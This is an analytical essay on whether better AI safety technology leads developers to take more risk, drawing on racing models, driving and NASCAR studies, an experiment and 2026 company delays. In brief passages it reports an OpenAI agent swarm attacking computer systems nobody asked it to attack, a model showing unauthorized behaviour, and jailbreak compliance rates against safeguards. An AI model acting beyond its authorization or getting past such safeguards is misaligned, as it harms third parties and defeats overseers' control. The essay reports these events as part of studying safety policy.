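Likewise, a faster threshold makes pacing possible at 1 percent but doesn't make firms switch to it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm slightly ahead at the threshold considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival would then pace too, the slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival always races, the slowdown brings only a short safe period, and the firm loses its lead. In that case, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448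 for racing at once.

The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives a more hopeful result. One company's credible commitment to move more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down as well, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium, the rival would keep racing if one firm slowed down, so the firms would have to change their plans together.

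The abstract of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* says that only pacing survives in the high-hazard region, but the theorem compares only these two patterns and doesn't rule out every other equilibrium. It also covers only strategies that depend on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold, so neither firm can punish the other for past behaviour.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider threats. Both firms might agree to pace, with the threat that they will race forever if either breaks the agreement. This threat sustains pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so it does not move the lower cutoff. In the example with *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 1 percent, firms that start level at the threshold race in every equilibrium, whatever threats they make. This stronger result requires firms to be impatient enough, and a discount rate of 15 percent is high enough here.

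Cooperation isn't always safe either. If two firms are patient enough and their profits rise quickly enough with their own capability, they can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Each earns more than it would by pacing, and both accept some risk of disaster.

### A hazard that grows, and firms already in danger

The danger may also grow as firms move further beyond the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise a growing danger by its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount, and the cutoffs then apply to that hazard.

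Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by one percentage point for each unit beyond it. With *g* = 0.5, the effective hazard is about 3.0 percent, so both patterns are equilibria. If *g* rises to 0.8, racing firms move away from the threshold more slowly, and the effective hazard drops to about 1.5 percent. The lower hazard alone would encourage racing, but the upper cutoff drops further, from 3.5 to 1.4 percent, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress never favours racing in this comparison, as long as the hazard doesn't rise at an increasing rate with distance.

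Even very fast progress may not rule out racing. If the hazard rises by only half a percentage point per unit, racing remains an equilibrium whenever the threshold moves more slowly than the firms' maximum speed. More patient firms are more inclined to pace, because they give more weight to the higher hazards later in a race.

Pacing firms that start above the threshold must first decide whether stopping is worthwhile. With a constant hazard of 3 percent and *g* = 0.5, two level firms would pause if they were up to 0.83 units above the threshold, and wait up to 20 months for it to catch up. If they were further above it, they would race forever. With a hazard of 2.5 percent and the same *g*, the limit for pausing would fall to 0.44 units. With a hazard of 3 percent and *g* = 0.8, it would be 2.7 units.

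A single breakthrough might instead raise the threshold itself. Two firms 1.5 units above the threshold would race forever in the first of these cases, but if the threshold rose by one unit, they would pause for a year and then pace. Firms that were already pacing would race to the new threshold, using the whole breakthrough for capability without taking any risk.

### Systems that stay hidden until deployment

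So far each firm has seen immediately what the other was building. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that deploy each new system only after a fixed lag. Until then, the system stays secret and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can build a lead of (1 − *g*) units for every year of the lag before its rival finds out. The rival may then race in response, but the first firm keeps its lead.

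With *g* = 0.5, the longest lag at which pacing can survive falls from about eight years at a hazard of 3 percent to three years at 2.5 percent and thirteen months at 2.2 percent. A safety improvement can therefore end pacing even if the hazard stays above the lower cutoff. For example, if firms deploy their systems two years after building them, cutting the hazard from 3 to 2.2 percent ends pacing.

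Revealing internal progress earlier has the same effect as shortening the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, could work inside each firm and do this. The arrangement becomes more valuable as the technology gets safer, up to the point where both firms would rather race anyway.

### How far the frontier goes when stopping is visible

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume a different kind of danger, which comes from advancing the technology and ends when both firms stop. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, then keeps earning profits from what it has built.

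If both firms can see immediately when the other stops, the frontier never passes a certain ceiling. When the firms are equally advanced and one expects the other to stay where it is, advancing a little further would raise its profits by some proportion but also bring some chance of disaster. The ceiling is the first point at which that chance is at least as large as the proportional gain. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival has no reason to go further alone.

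There is also a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. In every equilibrium, the frontier ends up between the floor and the ceiling. Either both firms stop together at the ceiling, or they stop at different times and the later one stops below the ceiling.

Fudenberg and Koh show that a lower hazard moves both the floor and the ceiling outward. This can increase the total risk, as one of their examples shows. Two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with technology, and a level firm gains 80 percent in profit per unit of progress. The hazard starts at 20 percent per year and grows exponentially, at a rate of 0.4 per unit. The ceiling is then about 3.5, where the hazard reaches 80 percent per year. The numbers are useful for drawing graphs but are not forecasts. If the firms stop together at the ceiling, the chances of disaster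 are as follows:

| Safety improvement | Risk if firms still stopped at 3.5 | New ceiling | Risk after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 3.5 | 78% |
| Halves the hazard at every level | 53% | 5.2 | 83% |
| Halves the growth rate of the hazard | 63% | 6.9 | 95% |

In both cases, the firms more than compensate for the safer technology. They always continue until the hazard reaches 80 percent, which takes longer with a safer technology. They face lower hazards along the way, but for long enough that a disaster becomes more likely.

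The result depends on the danger ending when development stops. If a dangerous technology instead remains dangerous forever, a firm can't escape the existing hazard by stopping, so it weighs its gain only against the increase in the hazard. The rule for stopping becomes

proportional gain ≤ (increase in hazard) / (*r* + hazard)

Suppose *r* is 10 percent, one more unit raises profits by 4.3 percent, and the hazard rises by half a percentage point per unit. The right side is about 4.2 percent at a hazard of 2 percent, so the firm continues, but about 4.5 percent at a hazard of 1 percent, so the firm stops. Reducing the hazard by the same amount at every level shortens the race here, because firms have more expected future profit to lose. Fudenberg and Koh call the opposite case, where severe background risk makes firms careless, a "nothing left to lose" effect.

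In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lower hazard favours racing even though the danger also continues during a pause. The difference is that the safety threshold keeps rising, so firms that wait long enough can escape the danger completely.

*Racing to Ruin* also treats only the frontier as dangerous. If the second firm's system added to the risk, then when one firm stopped, it would be safer for the other to continue. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could encourage the remaining firm to race for longer, which would be a form of risk compensation.

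### Slow news

A firm that stops before its rival knows about the danger takes a risk. Its technology stays the same while the rival's improves, and the danger continues until the rival learns of it and stops too.

In a simplified example, the hazard is constant at 1 per year, so a race lasts a year on average before a disaster. Racing forever is worth 1.2 years of current profit to each firm, while an immediate joint stop is worth 10 years. If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to detect that its rival has stopped, endless racing and a joint stop are both equilibria. If detection is faster, every equilibrium eventually ends in a stop. Even detection that takes almost 15 years is fast enough because a joint stop is worth so much more than racing that a small chance of it justifies stopping first.

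If the hazard were 0.6 per year instead of 1, endless racing would be an equilibrium at any average lag above 7 years. A safer technology therefore also requires faster detection here to rule out endless racing.

Even with fast detection, firms do not stop exactly at the ceiling. Each prefers that the other stop first, so that it can improve its own technology a little more before following. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as a war of attrition. The expected overshoot is of the same order as the detection lag, so it is small when detection is fast.

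### Doubts about a rival's rationality

So far, each firm has been certain that the other is rational. Now suppose each thinks the other might be a type that never stops. A firm that stops first against such a rival gains nothing, because the race continues and the firm earns less until the disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust, where trust is the probability that a rival is rational. In the same example, with a hazard of 1 and an average detection lag of two years, the boundaries between the zones are about 9 and 17 percent. Below 9 percent, endless racing is the only equilibrium, even if both firms are in fact rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop together at a date they both expect, but neither would stop first on its own, so endless racing is also an equilibrium. Above 17 percent, a rational firm would rather stop first than race forever with a rival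 it expects to respond. This limits the chance that two rational firms never stop, which is at most 4 percent when trust is 50 percent.

These boundaries are low because the example makes a joint stop so valuable. If the hazard were 0.6, endless racing would be the only equilibrium at any trust below about 38 percent. Two firms with a trust of 30 percent could have stopped together before the safety improvement, but not after it. The improvement would change the overall risk less than this suggests, because at such low trust at least one firm is probably irrational and would eventually cause a disaster anyway.

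Faster detection can make matters worse when trust is low. With a hazard of 1 and a trust of about 8 percent, rational firms may stop together as long as the average detection lag is longer than about 2.3 years. With a shorter lag, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, because it loses little by waiting for proof. As a result, neither stops. It becomes worthwhile to stop first only when the lag falls below about seven months. A government might therefore need to improve monitoring between distrustful rivals a great deal before it helped.

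### Fixed safety progress and known danger

Both papers study two firms. The argument for a ceiling extends to more firms, because the last one still racing would stop at the ceiling and the others can anticipate this. The results on pacing and trust may be harder to extend, since any additional firm might not cooperate.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. Real firms that slowed down could move some researchers and computing power to safety research. If this raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing would be worth more than racing even at a hazard of 1 percent. But racing could also speed up safety research if more capable systems were good at it, which would weaken the case for slowing down.

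The firms also know the hazard and agree on it. If the true hazard were 3 percent but both firms believed it was 1 percent, they would race, and the chance of disaster within 20 years would be 45 percent instead of the 18 percent they expected. An exaggerated safety claim could therefore end pacing as easily as a real improvement.

Uncertainty can also make firms more cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. They treat this as a potential distortion because too few firms may enter. A first-mover advantage can have the opposite effect and make firms deploy too early. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can't learn about the danger by waiting, so neither effect can arise from such learning.

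## Evidence from driving, motor racing and experiments

In the models, risk compensation can offset anywhere from none to more than all of the safety benefit. Most attempts to measure it study driving and motor racing, where accidents are common enough to count.

### Peltzman's study of American cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring cars to have seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a stronger windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. In a 1975 study, Peltzman used trends in published death rates, and their relation to economic and other variables, to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He then compared this estimate with the number who did die.

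Peltzman found no fall in total deaths. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, and non-fatal accidents increased. He concluded that drivers had offset virtually the whole safety gain by taking more risk. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the finding he was most confident of, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he made the claim about drivers more cautiously, describing the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

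Peltzman's result depends heavily on his estimate of deaths without the rules. If that estimate is too low, the rules look useless even if people did not change how they drove. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman combined different kinds of deaths. After he changed the model to account for whether cars or motorcycles were involved, the rules appeared to have reduced deaths, with no effect on pedestrians.

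Later re-analyses also found smaller offsets. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model gave quite different results, and estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but much less than the direct benefit of the devices. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

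In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. He added that his critics accept the basic theory and that the debate is about how large the response is in particular cases.

### Seat belts, airbags and driver assistance

American states adopted seat belt laws at different times, which allows a better test than a single national change would. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav used data on belt use and deaths in every state from 1983 to 1997. They compared states that had just passed a law with states that had not, so they could separate the effect of belts from nationwide trends such as safer cars.

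Cohen and Einav first estimated how much seat belt laws increased belt use, then how much that increase reduced deaths. Simply comparing belt use with deaths can make belts look harmful, because people are more likely to wear them when driving is dangerous. They reproduced some earlier findings of this kind and showed that the findings disappeared once the analysis used only the changes in belt use that came from the laws.

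Seat belt laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points where they needed another reason. Each extra percentage point saved about 136 lives a year. Raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, or 4 to 8 percent of all traffic deaths.

Cohen and Einav looked for risk compensation in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts do not protect these people, so more of them should die if belted drivers become careless. They found no statistically significant increase. However, there were only about 5,000 such deaths a year, compared with 35,000 among car occupants, so a small increase could have gone undetected.

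The number of lives saved was also well below the federal government's estimate of 5,536. Compensation might explain part of the difference, but so might the kind of person who obeyed the laws. Cautious people are more likely to comply, and they may already have been less likely to crash.

Studies that use only crash reports cannot settle the question. Researchers often compare a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same crash, which helps measure how much a belt protects but not whether wearing it made the crash more likely. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that this problem affects most research on car safety. Controlled experiments remove the danger that would make a real driver careful. State totals avoid both problems, but researchers can use them only where something like a change in the law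 creates a suitable comparison.

The evidence on airbags is less clear. According to Reason's *Subtle Impact*, Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found in 1995 that drivers of cars with airbags had more accidents and caused more, enough to cancel the drivers' own safety benefit. But people who choose a car with airbags may differ from those who don't, so the extra accidents need not be a response to the airbags. On driver assistance, Maheshri and Winston cite their own 2025 work with Yu as credible evidence that even low levels of automation reduce accidents and deaths. If drivers compensate for this technology, they evidently don't cancel all of its benefit.

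### Stock car racing

Motor racing resembles the models more closely than ordinary driving does, because drivers compete directly for a prize, and it is also easier to study. In NASCAR, the main American stock car racing organisation, similar cars race on the same tracks, mostly in dry weather, and safety equipment is compulsory. Sobel told Insurance Journal (2007), in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, that these conditions let him and Nesbit test how the same drivers responded to safer cars.

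Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, analysed races from 1972 to 1993. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that they found a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. Accidents became more common, but total injuries still fell. Sobel and Nesbit also looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty. These drivers also had more accidents as cars became safer, so the result does not seem to come only from reckless newcomers joining the sport.

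Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a restraint that limits the movement of a driver's head and neck in a crash. They treated NASCAR's decision to make it compulsory as a natural experiment and used data on each race. The restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but the number of accidents per race rose, as did the risk to spectators and pit crews. Because the rule applied to every driver, this design is more vulnerable than the seat belt study to other changes at about the same time.

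A later study by Andrew Maness covers 662 races between 1994 and 2013. He found that a 10 percent improvement in driver safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8 percent, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014). Together, the head restraint, softer track barriers and a redesigned car increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6 percent.

Only the evidence from Formula One suggests full compensation. In *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Potter estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them.

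### Accidents and injuries

Crashes in racing can increase while injuries fall, because the number of injuries is the number of crashes multiplied by the chance of injury in each. A head restraint lowers that chance, while drivers who take more risks crash more often.

To see what the NASCAR estimates would mean for injuries, suppose there are 100 accidents, each with a 10 percent chance of injury, and safer cars reduce that chance to 9 percent. Suppose also that accidents rise in proportion to reckless driving.

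| Drivers' response | Accidents | Injuries | Safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9.0 | None |
| Sobel and Nesbit's estimate | 102 | 9.2 | 18% |
| Maness's highest estimate | 103.8 | 9.3 | 34% |
| Full compensation | 111.1 | 10.0 | 100% |

On these assumptions, NASCAR drivers keep most of the safety gain. The racing studies are better evidence of risk compensation than Peltzman's, but they suggest a much smaller effect than he claimed.

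A head restraint protects the driver but not people outside the car, such as mechanics in the pit lane. More accidents therefore put those people in more danger, even if drivers are safer. An AI safety method could have a similar effect if it mainly prevented failures that cost the developer money. The developer might then lose less money but put bystanders in more danger by deploying its systems more boldly.

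Drivers also want to avoid accidents that do not injure them, since a crash can wreck the car and lose them the race. A head restraint does not prevent these losses, which limits how much risk drivers will add. In most of the models of technology races, by contrast, better safety technology makes the disaster itself less likely, and the disaster is the competitors' main reason for caution. The response could therefore be larger than in NASCAR.

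### Why racing drivers might respond more

Compensation appears to be strong in racing. Trammell attributes this to drivers being far from their performance boundary, since a little extra speed can win a race. A commuter, by contrast, might save only a few minutes by driving as fast as the car allows, and traffic and speed limits already restrict most journeys.

Drivers can take more risk in ways other than closing the gap between their chosen speed and the car's maximum speed. A driver already at full throttle can still try to squeeze between two other cars, which Building Speed gives as an example of a risk that becomes more attractive when drivers expect to walk away from a crash. In the models' terms, this driver has reached a performance boundary for speed but not for overtaking.

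This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Racing drivers differ from commuters in how much they gain from speed and in having rivals, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effects of these differences. Racing drivers also may not offset a larger share of a safety gain than ordinary drivers do. The NASCAR estimates imply that drivers offset roughly a fifth to a third of the gain, while estimates for ordinary driving range from almost none to all of it. A better test would compare the same drivers' responses to safer cars in races with large and small prizes.

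### An experimental AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people acted as companies in a technology race. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Each could see the other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. Unsafe also paid more in the round itself:

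| Own choice | Payoff if rival chooses Safe | Payoff if rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner, or either player in a tie, could then lose everything earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

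These risks made a large difference to what players could expect to earn. Two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe, they would expect 61 units with a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 with 60 percent and only 7 with 90 percent. Yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time in every group:

| Maximum risk | Share of Unsafe choices | Setback risk for a winner with average choices |
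|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |

The experiment varied the maximum risk between groups rather than safety technology directly. Each person played under only one maximum risk, and nobody received a better safety method during a race. But a lower maximum risk makes the same choices less dangerous, as better safety technology does, so comparing the groups can give some indication of whether people take more risks when the danger is lower.

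In the comparison the researchers had planned in advance, lowering the maximum risk from 90 to 60 percent produced no sign of compensation. For a winner to face the same danger in both groups, the share of Unsafe choices would have had to rise from 56 to about 85 percent, but it did not rise.

The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose Unsafe more often, but its members could not fully compensate for the lower risk because always choosing Unsafe carried a risk of only 10 percent. The researchers also added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

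A rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 percent. Another regression allowed for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout. There, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.3 for a participant who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the association may therefore come from pairs settling into a shared habit.

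The effect of falling behind is less certain than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so participants who were behind were more likely to take risks. But this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the participant's first choice in the race. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again.

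Both findings came from exploratory analysis. The researchers did not assign players to fall behind or give them rivals who made particular choices, so the results do not establish what caused the behaviour. No group played without a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Losing a pound or two is also a much weaker deterrent than a serious car crash, let alone a catastrophe.

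A closer test of risk compensation would let some pairs unlock a better safety method halfway through a race and give them more than two speeds to choose from. It could also make both players lose their earnings in a disaster, as in most of the models.

### From repeated crashes to a single disaster

Drivers can learn from experience how dangerous their behaviour is. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40 percent for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed. Deaths were back at their earlier level after two years. Drivers may have been more careful while the change seemed dangerous, then relaxed as they got used to it.

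AI developers could not learn in this way from a disaster that ended civilisation. They would have to judge a safety method from tests and smaller incidents, which may be poor guides to how well it works in a much more capable system. If they overestimated the method, they might use it to justify a large increase in capability without seeing the accidents that would reveal their mistake. We cannot tell from the driving evidence how likely this error is.

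Long periods without a disaster might also weaken caution. Building Speed reports that only eight of the full-time drivers in NASCAR's top series in 2015 had raced there when drivers were still dying on the track, and raises the concern that people in the sport were forgetting the danger. This is a conjecture about racing, but a similar problem could arise with AI, where the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about the chance of a first one.

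The other major difference from AI is who bears the risk. A racing driver bears much of the risk of a crash, and participants in the experiment risked only their own earnings. An AI disaster could kill everyone, including the developer's rivals. The closest parallel is the danger to people outside the car, and the evidence on that is mixed. The risk to pit crews rose in NASCAR, but belt use had no clear effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

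The racing studies therefore make it more plausible that AI developers would respond to better safety technology by taking more risk, but their percentages do not predict how much of the safety gain would be lost. If a disaster can happen only once, researchers cannot measure compensation by counting disasters before and after a breakthrough. They would have to look at what developers do, such as whether they release more capable systems or give systems more freedom once a new safety method is available.

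## Whether AI developers now hold back for safety

In most of the models, developers offset better safety technology only if fear of a disaster was holding them back. To apply the models to AI, we therefore need to know how much developers hold back.

### From little restraint to some

One reader of Trammell's 2024 post on risk compensation replied that AI developers did not seem to be holding back much and might never do so. If they went ahead at nearly full speed until they either succeeded or caused a catastrophe, they would not offset safety improvements by taking more risks, and safety work would simply be good.

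Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint yet, but thought there was a good chance they would show more as systems became more capable and dangerous. If they do, a safety method that lowers risk today, while restraint is low, could in a few years make developers less cautious than they would have been without it.

Anthropic's chief executive describes a change like the one Trammell expected. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious cyberattacks. By September 2026 he had come to favour a slower pace, because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because a swarm of agents run by OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

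### Protections built in advance

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than any of its earlier models. The protections were meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying it. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on the protections because it expected that models in the near future might need them.

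Anthropic's policy required these protections unless the company could establish that a model was far enough below a danger threshold. Without the protections, Anthropic would have had to finish that assessment first or postpone the release, so having them may have allowed an earlier release. But Anthropic does not describe holding back a finished model until the protections were ready, so the case is weak evidence of risk compensation.

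Compensation could go unnoticed. A company that builds its safeguards early never has to delay a model, so outsiders see no restraint, even if the company would have delayed the model by a year if it had lacked those safeguards.

### A model released once its safeguards were ready

The clearest case began in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because it was so much more capable than the company's previous models. Anthropic let only a limited group of partners use it, for defensive cybersecurity work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

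Anthropic said in April that wider access would depend on better safeguards. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which was more capable than any model it had offered to the public before, and said its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". Because Anthropic had named this condition in advance, the safeguards probably caused the release.

The main safeguard is a set of separate AI systems that check users' requests. They pass requests about cybersecurity, and most about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Vetted partners can use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

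If the checks never failed, the public would get no more help with dangerous tasks than the older model already gave, and the whole benefit of the safeguards would be greater usefulness. If they sometimes fail, misuse by the public is more likely than it was when the public had no access. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the checks, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. The release could still have made the world safer overall, for example by helping people find and repair flaws in their software.

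Anthropic still holds back in the most dangerous areas. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company made Fable 5.1 generally available in September but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. Better safeguards could lead it to widen access to Mythos 5.1 too.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

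OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to this finding and to the Hugging Face incident. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level but judged the safeguards sufficient for release, with tighter limits on the most advanced cyber abilities.

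Here too, the company made its safeguards a condition for going ahead. In OpenAI's tests, Astra complied with 8.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 41 percent. If people made the same requests of both models, Astra would do less harm as long as each successful request to it was less than about 4.8 times as harmful as one to Sol. But attackers can try again after a refusal, and they have more reason to try with a more capable model, so these figures aren't enough to determine which model is safer to release.

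OpenAI held back again in September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

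These decisions show that fear of harm limits what the two companies do, at least for a while. They also show that the companies deliberately tie capability to safety technology. Waiting until safeguards are good enough prevents some reckless releases, but it also means that better safeguards lead to earlier or wider releases.

### How far below full speed

When a company holds back for safety, it may do so only slightly. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company was not responding to a specific incident. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), it might wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Anthropic has delayed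 its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a second measure, under which the company waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, he reasons, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Anthropic's plans a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

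Both critics ask whether the companies are moving slowly enough to be safe, but risk compensation depends on how much faster they would move if they had no safety worries. A company that holds back by only a few weeks is not very careful, but it also has little restraint to give up when safety technology improves.

Suppose that a company developing at full speed doubles its capability every year, and that risk is proportional to capability divided by safety technology. The company faces a 20 percent risk, and then a breakthrough doubles safety technology. If the company kept its capability constant, the risk would fall to 10 percent, but the company returns to full speed instead.

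| How far the company was behind full speed | Increase in capability | New risk | Safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 8% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 6 months | 41% | 14.1% | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% | 20% | 100% |

If a delay of six weeks were the only restraint, compensation could cancel only a small part of a large safety improvement. But capability in the models also includes how widely a developer deploys a system. Anthropic kept Mythos from nearly all of its customers for two months, which was a much larger restriction than a short delay in training. Compensation currently seems more likely for methods that make a finished AI model safe to release than for methods that make training safer.

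Companies can have reasons to hold back other than fear of a disaster. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, while the company was facing criticism from people concerned about AI safety. If caution pleases investors or critics, a company may stay somewhat cautious even after the technology becomes safer. One rise in a share price is weak evidence for this, but it suggests that a delay can hurt a company less than the simplest race models assume.

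### What happens when rivals go ahead

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if models outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic's explanation discussed a developer pausing alone. Fudan University summarises a report in which a laboratory makes a similar case. The laboratory argues that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims, so a pause would have to include leading laboratories in several countries and be effectively verified.

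If a company relaxes its standards when rivals go ahead, a safety method can affect more than the company that uses it. Suppose company A will release a powerful model as soon as it has a certain safeguard, and company B will hold back its own model only as long as A does. If researchers give the safeguard to A alone, A releases a protected model and B then releases an unprotected one. Giving it to both would at least protect both models. But if a third company has already released its model and B has stopped holding back, giving B the safeguard simply makes B's model safer.

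Several leaders say they would slow down if others did. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He answered "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, whatever other companies did. He left shared limits on the speed of development to an industry-wide agreement.

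Promises to slow down if rivals do the same require no action until rivals agree, so they are weaker evidence of restraint than an actual delay. They suggest that competition pushes companies to build more capable AI than they would if they decided together. The same companies may still be building much less capable AI than they would if it were harmless, and risk compensation is possible only if they are holding back in this way.

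Anthropic's November delay is more informative because the company did not wait for its rivals. But there are limits to what it will do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

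### Could safety research do more harm than good?

Safety research could backfire by moving a system into the dangerous valley, where deployment is profitable for the developer but bad for society. Guest and colleagues note that a developer can enter the valley without knowing it, because both the risk and the reliability of safety methods are uncertain. A valley may also exist before deployment, if a system is dangerous even during training and better safety methods lead a company to start or continue training it.

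An essay on the forum LessWrong describes two reasons why a company might not deploy a powerful AI system, both of which safety research can weaken. The system might fail too often to be profitable. For instance, nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby. The company's leaders might also fear that the system would kill them.

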